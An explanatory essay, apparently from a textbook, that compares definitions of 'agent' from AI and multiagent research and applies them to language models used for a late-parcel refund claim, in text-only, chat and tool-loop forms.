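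Wooldridge and Jennings use the term *benevolence* for the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what others ask. Alonso notes that researchers who make this assumption need not give an agent a reason to accept a task. Without that assumption, the terms of an offer affect whether an agent accepts it.

### What is an agent autonomous from?

B controls its own actions, but someone else programmed it to avoid losses. Whether B counts as autonomous depends on the definition, and multiagent researchers use several. Wooldridge and Jennings require only that an agent operate without direct intervention and have some control over its actions and internal state. B meets this definition, as does a thermostat that no one can adjust.

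Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and whatever it is autonomous from. An agent may be autonomous from its environment, meaning that outside stimuli do not simply dictate its behaviour, or from other agents, which he calls social autonomy. In conference slides, Castelfranchi (2011) added that autonomy can also vary with the context and the goal. Carrier A might be autonomous from the manager in choosing its route but wholly dependent on the manager for work.

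He also separates executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. A delivery drone that picks its own route to an address its operator typed in has executive autonomy, because it decides how to reach the goal but not what the goal is. An agent with motivational autonomy, which Castelfranchi regards as the complete form, has goals of its own. It can still adopt someone else's goal for its own reasons, as A does when it accepts the delivery for the money. Castelfranchi observes that beliefs don't work this way, since paying A can get it to drive to the bridge but can't make it believe that the bridge is open.

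*Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, describes how some researchers measure an agent's independence. In one scheme, an agent that makes a decision alone has complete autonomy over it, an agent that shares the decision has less the more others take part, and an agent that only follows commands has none. This suits designers who want to adjust a program's freedom as they come to trust it, much as an employer supervises a new employee closely at first. The scheme doesn't specify who should decide when the program needs more supervision, and the program itself may not be a good judge.

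Luck and colleagues prefer an absolute sense of autonomy, in which an agent is autonomous if it can generate its own goals. The manager in the delivery example is less independent because it depends on A to move the crate. But if the manager generated the goal of moving the crate, depending on A does not make it less autonomous in this sense. Luck and colleagues concede that independence is a useful approximation of autonomy in practice, because it comes in degrees and engineers can measure it.

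*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) divides the world into three nested classes. An object is anything with attributes and possible actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may belong to someone else. An autonomous agent is an agent with motivations, which are preferences that give rise to goals.

Luck and d'Inverno's best-known example is a coffee cup. The cup is an agent while it serves someone's goal, such as holding their coffee or, turned upside down, keeping a pile of papers from blowing away. When it serves nobody's purpose, it is just an object. A waiter who sees a half-full cup has to work out whether someone is still using it, and so whether it is an agent, before he clears it away. Luck and d'Inverno complain that other researchers had quoted a dictionary definition of "agent" without its second sense, "one who acts for another".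 Counting the cup as an agent restores that sense, but it also drops the requirement that an agent perceive anything.

They argue that some agents must produce their own goals, because otherwise the chain of agents adopting goals from other agents would never end. They describe a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates the goal of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may instead generate the goal of recharging its batteries, and if it is about to overheat, it may decide to pause.

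Unlike the cup, the robot chooses between goals, though it is less clear that the goals are its own. Luck and d'Inverno say that a motivation, unlike a goal, is not a describable state of affairs in the environment, and they give greed as an example. But they define the robot's "hunger" in terms of maintaining power levels and its "achievement" in terms of fixing tyres, and a designer chose both. The robot generates its goals from these motivations, so the designer still influences the goals indirectly. Evolution could be said to influence human goals in the same way, through appetites, which may be why Luck and colleagues treat motivations as innate.

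These theories also differ on simple cases. Wooldridge defines agents as autonomous, so he would not call a coffee cup an agent. For Luck and d'Inverno, most everyday objects become agents as soon as someone uses them, and only some agents are autonomous. From here on, "autonomy" by itself means control over one's own state and actions without others' direct intervention.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

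The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is one account of how an agent should decide what to do, and it shows what the strong notion looks like in a working program. Wooldridge traces it to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do, and to a research project at the Stanford Research Institute in the mid-1980s. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later developed a family of logics to state the properties of BDI agents precisely.

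A BDI agent stores three sets. Its beliefs, B, are its information about the world. Its desires, D, are the options it currently sees. Its intentions, I, are the options it has committed itself to. When a new percept p arrives, the program runs four steps:

B := brf(B, p)
D := options(B, I)
I := filter(B, D, I)
return execute(I)

Suppose carrier A's van runs on a program of this kind. It has the crate on board and intends to deliver it by noon and to cross the river by the bridge. When a traffic report arrives that the bridge is closed, the belief revision function, brf, replaces the belief that the bridge is open with the belief that it is closed. The options function finds that the van could now take the tunnel or return to the depot. The filter function drops the intention to use the bridge, keeps the intention to deliver the crate and adopts the tunnel route. Finally, execute selects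 an intention the van can act on at once, such as turning left at the next junction.

Planning happens inside this cycle. The intention to deliver the crate leads the options function to propose ways of doing so, and the one that the filter selects becomes a more specific intention, which prompts further options. The agent goes on in this way until it reaches something it can do immediately. Wooldridge adds the condition that

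filter(B, D, I) ⊆ I ∪ D,

which says that every intention must be either an old intention or a current option. An agent cannot commit itself to something it never considered.

The model's distinctive feature is that intentions persist. While the van intends to deliver the crate by noon, it does not consider another job that would take until two o'clock, and it can plan its afternoon assuming the crate will be gone. It therefore doesn't have to reconsider everything constantly. But it should drop an intention once it has achieved it, can no longer achieve it or has lost the reason for it, so it needs to spend some time reconsidering.

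David Kinny and Georgeff studied how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They compared bold agents, which never reconsidered, with cautious agents, which did so constantly, and varied how fast the world changed. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a plan would fail and could take advantage of new opportunities. Designers therefore have to fit the balance between pro-activeness and reactivity to the environment.

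Engineers used the Procedural Reasoning System, a BDI program by Georgeff and Amy Lansky, to build a system that diagnosed faults in the space shuttle's reaction control system and another that managed air traffic at Sydney airport. These uses are evidence that the three sets are a good way to organise a complicated program, but they don't settle whether an entry in the set B is a belief in the same sense as a pilot's belief.

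### Agents as holders of preferences

Other multiagent researchers take their idea of an agent from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An agent in this sense has preferences over outcomes, represented by a utility function, and a set of actions to choose from. A company, a person and a ten-line program can all qualify. According to Alonso, this approach suits multiagent systems because each designer controls only one agent and does not know how the others work, but can still assume that each is trying to do well for itself.

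In the kind of negotiation he describes, one agent proposes a deal, such as "I will do action 1 if you do action 2". The other can accept it, reject it or make a counteroffer. These rules make up the protocol. Each agent also has a strategy, a function from the history of the negotiation to the agent's next move.

The delivery example left out strategy. A's cost was 40, but the protocol didn't require it to bid 45. If A had known that B couldn't compete and that C was busy, it could have bid 50 and gained 10. If it had suspected that a rival would bid 44, it might have bid 43. A's best bid depends on what the others are likely to do, and their bids depend on what they expect A to do.

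Researchers therefore look for strategies in Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Alonso illustrates this with the prisoners' dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each the same deal. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets six months. If both testify, each gets five years.

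A suspect who testifies goes free instead of serving six months if the other stays silent, and serves five years instead of ten if the other testifies too. Testifying is better in both cases, so both testify and serve five years, although each would have served only six months if both had stayed silent. The equilibrium is stable, but it is good for neither suspect. Someone who designs a marketplace for programs has reason to worry about this, because every program in it could be rational and the result could still be poor.

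A game theorist can work all this out without knowing how the suspects reason or whether they have intentions in Bratman's sense. A BDI designer starts with what the program stores and how often it reconsiders. The two approaches sometimes overlap. Alonso lets a negotiating agent's strategy depend on its beliefs and intentions, and Wooldridge's filter function drops an intention when the expected cost of achieving it exceeds the expected gain. Still, an agent can satisfy one description and not the other. A fixed bidding rule may be the best strategy in a given auction even if the program following it has nothing resembling a belief.

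### How the two usages compare

Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, offer a useful scale for placing the two usages. At the broad end, anything that helps explain a change is an agent, including glaciers and forest fires. At the narrow end, only things capable of genuinely goal-directed action are agents, which Barnard and Simon think requires the ability to represent the goal. They want to say that a glacier is not an agent in the way a football player is, even though both can uproot a young tree. But they admit that they have no reliable way to sort the cases in between. A definition fixed in advance would probably exclude too much, and accepting whatever looks purposive would include too much.

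The general AI usage is stricter than broad agency because it requires perception. The multiagent usage is closer to narrow agency, although the weak notion requires goal-directed behaviour but not that the system represent its goals.

| | General AI usage | Multiagent usage |
|---|---|---|
| What makes something an agent | It perceives its environment and acts on it | Usually autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness |
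| What "autonomy" means | Learning from experience instead of relying on built-in knowledge | Control over one's own state and actions; for some researchers, independence from others or generating one's own goals |
| Other agents | Optional | Expected, with goals that may conflict |
| A request from another program | One more percept | Something the agent may refuse |
| Mental terms | Not required | Required only in the strong notion |
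| A thermostat | An agent | An agent under the loosest definition, but not under the weak notion |

Any system that satisfies the weak notion is also an agent in the general sense, because it must perceive its environment to be reactive and must act to control its actions. The thermostat shows that the reverse is not true. The two communities also use the same mathematics. In his account of the BDI model, Wooldridge writes the whole agent as a function from percepts to actions, so the carrier's van has an agent function just as a robot vacuum cleaner does.

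In practice the usages are closer than their definitions suggest. Russell and Norvig's list of what people expect from computer agents already covers most of the weak notion. It mainly omits social ability, but an automated taxi will need some of that too when it meets another car at a narrow bridge and one has to give way.

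## Is a language model that only returns text an agent?

Suppose a customer pays for express delivery, her parcel arrives eight days late, and she wants her money back. She gives a language model the order confirmation and requests a letter claiming a refund, which the model returns in a single completion. In a chat, the model's first reply might instead be a question about which delivery service she chose, and she might want a firmer second draft. In both cases the model only returns text, and the customer reads the letter and emails it to the shop herself.

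### The definitions applied to the letter

Under the broad AI definition, the model is an agent in both arrangements. It takes in typed words and displays text on a screen, which Russell and Norvig count as perceiving and acting. A pocket calculator meets the definition for the same reason, so we learn little by calling the model an agent in this sense. Still, the description seems more useful for the model than for a calculator, because writing a letter involves many choices, such as which facts to mention, how much to claim and how politely to ask.

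Russell and Norvig advise designers to begin by specifying a performance measure, an environment, actuators and sensors (PEAS). The sensors and actuators are easy to specify here because the model's input and output are both text. The performance measure is harder. If the aim is a well-written letter, someone could score the text alone. If the aim is a refund, the environment has to include the shop, which the model can affect only through the customer.

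The customer may be part of the machinery that carries out the model's action. *Agents and Environments*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, separates an agent's command from what happens next. An agent may issue a command to buy 12 rolls of paper and not get them because the store has run out or the price has changed. The letter could likewise be a command that the customer executes. But the customer may rewrite or delete the letter because she thinks it is a bad idea, whereas a store that has run out of paper has not judged the order at all.

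Franklin and Graesser would exclude the single completion for the same reasons as their payroll program: the letter has no effect on anything the model reads later, and the model runs once and stops. Chat use is harder to classify. If the customer complains that the draft is too polite, her complaint depends on the draft, so one reply has affected the next percept. Franklin and Graesser's one-sentence definition might therefore admit chat use. However, they derived it from a longer description of typical agents, which includes the condition that no other entity has to supply an agent's input or use its output, and the customer does both. They expected their definition to "fail around the edges", and chat use is near the edge.

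Wooldridge's basic definition requires an agent to act autonomously in an environment to meet its design objectives. A language model's network runs whenever other software calls it, like an object's public method, and at no other time. Xbiff, a background program that watches for new mail, can do far less than a language model, but it keeps checking without being asked.

A model can refuse some requests. If the customer asked for a letter claiming that the parcel never came, the model might decline because its developer trained it not to help with fraud. This gives it some of the control over behaviour that Wooldridge found missing in ordinary objects. But refusing is all it can do on its own initiative, and it can refuse only when someone sends it a request. The single completion does not meet his definition, and chat use probably does not either.

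*Autonomy*, one of the four properties in the weak notion, is limited in a language model that only returns text, for the reasons just given. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares agents built on language models with classic multiagent systems, also argues that reliance on prompts complicates genuine autonomy. It adds that random variation in a model's output may make its behaviour harder to predict and control. That is a problem for users, but it doesn't count for or against autonomy, because something can be unpredictable, like a die, without controlling anything.

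*Reactivity* requires timely responses to changes in the environment. A model generates a single completion from a fixed text, so if the shop refunds the money while the model is running, the letter will still include the request for a refund. In a chat, the model can respond to the refund, but only after the customer mentions it.

*Pro-activeness* requires initiative. In a chat, the model might suggest, without being asked, that the customer also claim the £6 for express delivery. But it can't start a conversation, so if the shop stops accepting complaints on Friday and she has forgotten, the model won't remind her. This limit comes more from the surrounding software than from the network, because a timer that sent the model the date each morning would give it a chance to produce a reminder.

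Whether the model has *social ability* depends on the version of the requirement. Chat use meets the 1995 version, which asked for interaction through some kind of language. Wooldridge's later version also involves dealing with others who have different goals, which the refund conversation hardly tests. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) similarly requires a social agent to operate in relation to roles, norms, expectations and relationships as well as to communicate. A good complaint letter respects the roles of customer and shop, but the model has no continuing relationship with either.

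| | Single completion | Chat use |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Not an agent: its output doesn't affect its later input | Borderline: its output affects its later input, but a person supplies the input and uses the output |
| Wooldridge's basic definition | Not an agent: it runs only on request | Probably not: a person starts every step |
| Autonomy | No | Little: it can decline or make suggestions |
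| Reactivity | No | Only to changes that the user reports |
| Pro-activeness | No | A little within a reply, but it can't begin |
| Social ability | Barely: one request and one reply | Yes for conversation, uncertain for dealing with conflicting goals |

### Compilers and MYCIN

Researchers faced similar cases long before language models. Wooldridge calls a program a functional system if it takes an input x and produces an output f(x), and his classic example is a compiler. A single completion fits this description well, with the context as x and the letter as f(x). The random draw complicates this only slightly, because we can treat the random numbers as part of the input, or say that the function returns a probability for every possible letter.

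The comparison also explains why a compiler doesn't need to be reactive. Any ordinary procedure rests on the assumptions that conditions won't change while it runs and that someone will still want the result. Those assumptions are usually safe when a model takes ten seconds to generate a letter, but they would be much less safe if it had to pursue the refund for three weeks.

A compiler's designers can specify which outputs are correct, whereas no specification determines which refund letter from the model is correct. This makes the model's task harder to check, but it doesn't make the model any more of an agent than the compiler.

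Chat use is closer to an expert system, a program that solves problems or gives advice in a specialised field. Wooldridge's example is MYCIN, which was meant to help physicians treat blood infections. The physician would give it facts about the patient through a series of exchanges, and MYCIN would draw conclusions from them. It did not examine the patient or administer any drug. Wooldridge calls such systems "disembodied" because they get their information through a user acting as a middleman and give advice to a third party. He adds that designers don't usually expect them to cooperate with other agents.

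The customer's role is much like the physician's, since she tells the model about the parcel and decides what to do with its answer. But MYCIN's advice could take effect only if a physician prescribed something, whereas the customer can send the model's letter to the shop unchanged, and the letter can persuade the person who reads it. In that respect the model is closer to acting on the shop than MYCIN was to acting on a patient.

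The two research traditions disagree about this kind of program. Wooldridge contrasts MYCIN with agents, though he accepts that some expert systems, especially those that control equipment in real time, look very much like agents. Russell and Norvig list a medical diagnosis system as an agent whose percepts are typed symptoms and answers. This fits their view that a keyboard and screen can be a real environment. So the disagreement about chatbots is partly an old one about whether a person at a keyboard is part of a program's environment or stands between the program and its environment.

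### Does a model perceive its own words?

Someone who considers a single completion enough for agency could point out that it contains a loop. Each token the program draws becomes part of the context for the next, so the model's output affects what it reads later. If an early sentence of the letter asks for a full refund, later sentences will argue for one. This meets a literal reading of Franklin and Graesser's condition that an agent affect its later percepts.

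The loop makes no difference to anyone outside the system, however. Suppose the model writes that the refund should be "full" with probability 0.7 and, if it does, gives the sum as £46 with probability 0.9. Then 63% of its letters contain a request for a full refund of £46. A machine that drew a complete letter in one step, giving each possible letter the same probability as the model does, would have no feedback, but the customer would receive each letter just as often. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the two machines have different agent programs but the same agent function.

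Sutton and Barto's rule that the environment is whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily also counts against the argument. The customer's request belongs to the environment, but the unfinished letter does not, because the model and the program that draws its tokens could put any words in it. Reading the draft is therefore more like consulting one's own notes than perceiving the environment. If reading the draft counted as perception, a payroll program that kept a running total would also meet the condition, and Franklin and Graesser's test would exclude very little.

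The feedback can still be useful. Developers now train many models to generate intermediate reasoning before an answer, so a model might first work out that 11 March is eight days after 3 March and then use that figure in the letter. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) treats this as something a standalone model can do and reserves "agentic" for systems that add interactivity and autonomy. This seems right, because reasoning can extract more from the order confirmation, but if the confirmation gives the wrong delivery address, the model can't find that out by generating more text.

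### Is the user the environment?

A better reply applies only to chat use. If m_k is the customer's k-th message and r_k the model's reply, a conversation has the form

m_1 → r_1 → m_2 → r_2 → ...

When a language model converses with a customer, each reply depends on all the messages so far, and each new message from the customer depends on what the customer has read. This matches Wooldridge's formal model of an agent and its environment, with the customer as the environment. A single completion ends with the first reply, r_1, before that reply can affect anything the model receives.

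The new messages also contain information that the model could not have generated. Suppose its reply is a question about whether the customer paid for express delivery. She checks her bank statement and confirms that she did, and the model's next draft includes a claim for the £6 charge. The question is an information-gathering action, which Russell and Norvig consider part of rationality. It therefore meets Franklin and Graesser's condition about later percepts, and partly meets their requirement that an agent act over time.

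Treating the customer as the model's environment may even answer the objection that a person has to give the model its input. Her typing would then be input from the environment, like the temperature of a room for a thermostat, and not an outside intervention.

Whether the customer is the environment depends on the task. In Russell and Norvig's example of a program that teaches English, the aim is to change what the pupil knows, so the pupil is the environment. The same is true of a user whom a chatbot calms. The refund is different because the money has to come from the shop. The customer can tell the model what the shop said, but she may leave things out or get them wrong, which makes her a middleman like MYCIN's physician. The same chat product could therefore interact directly with its environment in one conversation but not in another.

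Treating the user as the environment doesn't make the model autonomous in the multiagent sense, because the user still decides when each step happens and the model does nothing between messages.

### Words that change what people do

The best evidence that a model can act even if it only produces text, which some people would deny, comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position in UK politics from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. Software randomly assigned each participant to a language model that tried to persuade them, a human who tried to do the same, or a model that chatted about a non-political topic. The researchers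 did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

In the first two experiments, models working at full speed moved opinions by about 14 points more than the non-political chat. In the first experiment, they beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After 43 of them had practised against the AI and studied their own transcripts, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

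The models' lead disappeared when the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the limits. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the volume of information probably explains much of the advantage. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

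The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with only a £1 bonus at stake, so the results may not apply to a family argument or an election.

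Even so, the donations show that a model can change what people do without any tools, so the fact that it only produces text is a poor reason to deny that it acts on its environment. The experiments also bear on social ability in Wooldridge's stricter sense, because some of the people the models talked to did not share the aim the models had been set. Of the participants who at first opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

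A leaflet can raise donations too, so affecting people is not enough to make something an agent. A chat model differs from a leaflet because its next message depends on what the person has just typed. The persuasion evidence therefore supports calling a model an agent much more strongly when it is used in chat than when it produces a single completion, such as a refund letter. The letter might persuade the shop's staff, but the model that wrote it does not receive their reply.

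The experiments also don't establish autonomy. In their prompts, the researchers set the models' aim and told them to rely on information. This alone doesn't disqualify the models, because the canvassers also argued for causes someone else had chosen. But the canvassers could have turned the job down or quit halfway through, and the experiments didn't test whether a model could do anything comparable.

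### Why surveys of the field disagree

Some surveys nevertheless credit language models themselves with the properties of agents. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, find some form of all four properties of the weak notion in language models. They see autonomy in a model's ability to hold conversations, produce new ideas and perform tasks without detailed instructions. Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Action*, write that language models "are now serving as autonomous agents" and that, in this role, they can observe their environment, make decisions and take actions.

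Xi and colleagues' case is weaker for text-only use than it first appears. The customer can get a good letter even if she leaves a lot out of her request, which shows that the model is capable, but autonomy in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense concerns who controls its actions. Xi and colleagues' clearest example is Auto-GPT, a program that receives a task and a set of tools and then makes and carries out its own plans. For reactivity, they accept that language models have traditionally been confined to text and turn to systems with added senses and tools. For pro-activeness, they cite the reasoning that models produce when a user adds "let's think step by step" to a prompt, but this doesn't show initiative because the user asked for it.

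Xi and colleagues are also less committed to the claim than their list suggests. They write elsewhere that language models, strictly speaking, "merely function as conditional probability models". The list is part of an argument that a model is suitable as the main part of an agent's "brain", and a model could be suitable for that role without being an agent itself. Chowa and colleagues ask how language models evolve from passive models into active agents, which implies that some models are not agents yet.

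Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, use the words more narrowly. They call models passive because they produce output only in response to specific input, while agents have some autonomy. This usage fits text-only systems better, since most of the autonomy that Xi and colleagues describe appears only after someone adds tools and a loop. But a sharp division between models and agents would be awkward for chat use, which has some of the relevant properties to a small degree. Ke and colleagues avoid this problem by treating agentic behaviour as a spectrum.

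The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by an overlapping group that includes van Duijn and van der Meer, expresses the narrower usage as a formula, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". LLM stands for large language model, and the harness is the code around it that constructs prompts, processes answers, calls tools and keeps the cycle going without a person's help. In the refund conversation, the customer does much of this work by supplying the facts, judging each draft, asking for another and deciding when to stop.

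## When does a language model with tools become an agent?

Suppose the customer with the late parcel uses a product that can search her email and send messages from her account. She asks it to get her money back, then leaves for work. The model still only generates text, but the program around it runs some of that text as commands.

### The tool loop, step by step

The program begins by building a context from the customer's goal, the developer's instructions and a list of tools. Each entry in the list names a tool, explains what it does and specifies what a request for it must contain. A request to send an email, for instance, needs an address and a message. The program then repeats four steps:

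1. Run the network on the context and draw tokens until the output is complete.
2. Look for a tool request in the output. If there is none, show the output to the customer and stop.
3. Check that the rules allow the request, and carry it out.
4. Add the request and its result to the context, and return to step 1.

If a tool fails, the error message goes into the context too, so the model can correct its request on the next pass. Developers usually add other ways for the loop to end. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives errors and a maximum number of turns as examples.

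The refund claim might go like this:

| Pass | What the model requests | What the program adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the order | She paid £46, including £6 for express delivery; the parcel was due on 3 March and came on 11 March |
| 2 | Email the shop and claim £46 | Message sent |
| 3 | Wait for a reply | The shop refuses, because the courier caused the delay |
| 4 | Open the shop's delivery terms | The shop promises a refund if an express parcel is more than five days late |
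| 5 | Email the shop again, citing the terms | Message sent |
| 6 | Wait for a reply | The shop offers a £50 voucher instead of money |
| 7 | Ask the customer whether to accept | She says yes |
| 8 | Email the shop to accept | Message sent |
| 9 | Nothing: the model reports the result | The loop ends |

In pass 7 the program treats the customer as one more tool. It sends her a question, waits, and adds her answer to the context. Passes 3 and 6 may take days, and the network doesn't run while the program waits.

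The developer did not write a step for refusals. The model requested the delivery terms because the refusal appeared in its context. If the shop had agreed to pay at once, the model could have reported success on pass 4.

### An early version of the loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described an early form of this loop. At step t, their agent has the context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_(t-1), a_(t-1), o_t),

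where each o is an observation and each a is an action. It chooses its next action from a policy π(a_t | c_t), as a reinforcement learning agent does, and a language model supplies the policy. They used Google's PaLM-540B, left its weights fixed and put a few worked examples in the prompt.

The main addition in "ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" was to let the model generate "thoughts" between actions, such as a plan or a note about what a search had found. Formally, the paper enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought lengthens the context but doesn't affect the environment, so it produces no observation. This fits the view that a model reading its own draft is not perceiving anything.

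One test used questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. The model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it or finish with an answer, and the loop ended after at most seven steps. The model answered 27.4% of the questions correctly with thoughts and 25.7% without them. A model that reasoned step by step without access to Wikipedia did slightly better, at 29.4%. On a second test, of checking factual claims, the loop with thoughts scored 60.9% and reasoning alone scored 56.3%.

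Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions by hand and found that the two methods failed for different reasons. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful, and sometimes the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. ReAct did better on tasks that consist mostly of acting. It beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 in a simulated online shop.

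*ReAct* credited these results to combining reasoning with acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. It attributes performance in settings such as the household game to the close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt the method. This is a serious objection to the claim that thoughts help a model plan. It matters less for whether the system acts, because the program carries out the model's requests however they were produced. Training can also reduce the dependence on examples. When Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct went from the worst of four methods to the best.

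### Which definitions does the refund system meet?

The refund system and the text-only model are both agents in the broad AI sense. The description is more useful for the refund system, because a designer can treat the shop as part of the environment, email as an actuator, and the refund as the performance measure.

It also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition while the loop runs. Its first email leads to the refusal that the model then reads, so its actions affect what it later perceives. It acts over several days and sends its own messages to the shop. A goal that a customer typed in seems to count as much as the designer's goals that Franklin and Graesser accept. The system also fits Wooldridge's basic definition, since it chooses its steps while the customer is at work.

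The weak notion of agency is harder to meet in full. The system has only partial *autonomy*. It cited the delivery terms without anyone telling it to, but it can use only the tools on its list, and the program can block any request. In Castelfranchi's terms, it has executive autonomy because it chooses how to pursue the refund, but the customer chose the goal. It has even less autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense of learning from experience. The refusal changes what the system does next, but the weights stay fixed, so it will retain no information about this shop for the next late parcel unless the program saves a note.

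The system is mostly *reactive*. It responds to the refusal and to the voucher, but it perceives only what its tools report. If the shop paid the money into the customer's bank account without replying, the system would keep waiting for an email. ReAct's tendency to repeat a useless action is also a failure of reactivity.

The system shows *pro-activeness* when it opens the delivery terms without being told to, but it doesn't start the task on its own. A product that checked the inbox every morning for late parcels could do that, and would be much closer to the assistant that Wooldridge and Jennings imagined in 1995.

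The biggest change is in *social ability*. The shop does not share the customer's goal. It refuses the system's request, then makes a counteroffer. The system has to find an argument that will persuade the shop, as Wooldridge's stricter version of the requirement demands. This trace is invented, and a real system might negotiate poorly by accepting the first refusal or citing a term that doesn't exist, but it would still be negotiating.

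### How companies define agents

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had avoided the word for years and had once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. He uses "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. His definition doesn't mention a user because another language model sometimes sets the goal. It also doesn't require a separate memory, since the transcript of earlier steps already serves as short-term memory.

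Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, developers set the sequence of steps in code, while in an agent the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use.

A company could also build the refund system as a workflow. The program would look up the order, have a model draft a claim, and send it. If the shop refused, the program would have the model draft a second email citing the delivery terms. For this parcel, the workflow and the agent might send the same emails. But if the shop asked for a photograph of the packaging, the workflow would have no step for that, while a model in a tool loop could ask the customer to take one. Because one successful run can look the same either way, someone has to read the code or try other cases to tell whether a system is an agent in Anthropic's sense.

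OpenAI's practical guide defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which combines independence with the older idea of an agent as a representative. The guide excludes simple chatbots and single-turn uses of a model, because the model doesn't control how the work proceeds. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes an agent as able to "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within limits that people set, and doesn't mention acting for anyone. Willison calls OpenAI the biggest source of confusion he knows of, noting that it has used "agent" both for a feature that operates a web browser and for a programming library that is closer to his own definition.

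LangChain, a company that makes software for building these systems, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning the order in which the program carries out its steps (Ou, 2026, *What is an AI agent?*). Ou treats this as a matter of degree and describes six levels, from hand-written code to a system that builds and remembers its own tools. In an earlier post, *What is an agent?*, LangChain gives the same definition but admits that it isn't perfect, since people often think of agents as advanced, autonomous and human-like.

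These definitions disagree about simple systems. Suppose a shop uses a model to route incoming emails to refunds or technical support. The model decides what happens next, so the system has a little agency on Ou's scale. Anthropic classifies this design as a workflow. Under Willison's definition, it isn't an agent because it has no loop.

One problem with Willison's wording is that it covers many ordinary chatbots. A chatbot asked to recommend a restaurant may search the web, read the results and search again, which counts as running tools in a loop to achieve a goal. OpenAI distinguishes tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, such as sending emails. Requiring the second kind would exclude the chatbot, but it would also exclude a system that spent an hour researching a legal question and chose each search based on the last one. It seems better to accept that the chatbot is an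 agent, in Willison's sense, for the few seconds that it is searching. This matters little, because the chatbot controls only a few steps and does nothing in the user's name.

All these definitions are stricter than some of the marketing. Don Schuerman, chief technology officer of the software company Pegasystems, complained in Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent?* (2025) that people were applying the word to anything that "does stuff" with a language model inside it. But none of the companies requires what multiagent researchers usually want, such as interaction with others who have different goals. The companies' definitions mostly describe how developers have organised the software, while Russell and Norvig's describes only a system's inputs and actions.

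### Which part is the agent?

The refund system includes a network, a program, a transcript, some tools and a set of permissions. When people say that "the agent" emailed the shop, they may mean different parts of this system.

The network is an obvious candidate for the agent because it selected every action, but it has no memory of the claim. Its weights did not change during the claim, and the same network may have been helping someone else write to a landlord at the same time. All the system's information about this parcel was in the context. If the company had switched to a competitor's model after the shop's refusal, the new model could have continued the claim from the transcript.

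The network has no *permissions* either. The program holds the password to the customer's email account and the rules about what needs her approval. If the developer changed those rules so that the customer had to approve every email, the system would lose much of its autonomy, even though the network would stay the same.

The *stopping rule* doesn't belong to the network alone either, since the program and the customer can also end the loop.

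For a single task like this one, the best candidate for the agent is the running process, which consists of the network, program, transcript and tools used to pursue one goal. It starts with the customer's request, keeps a record of the refusal, has permission to email the shop and ends when the claim ends. The whole product is too large a unit, since it may run thousands of these processes at once, including some that might be working for the shop.

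Long-term memory complicates this answer. The product might save a note that the shop gave in after a second email, and use it in the customer's next claim. Her notes and permissions would then persist between runs, and each run would be more like one task done by a longer-lived agent.

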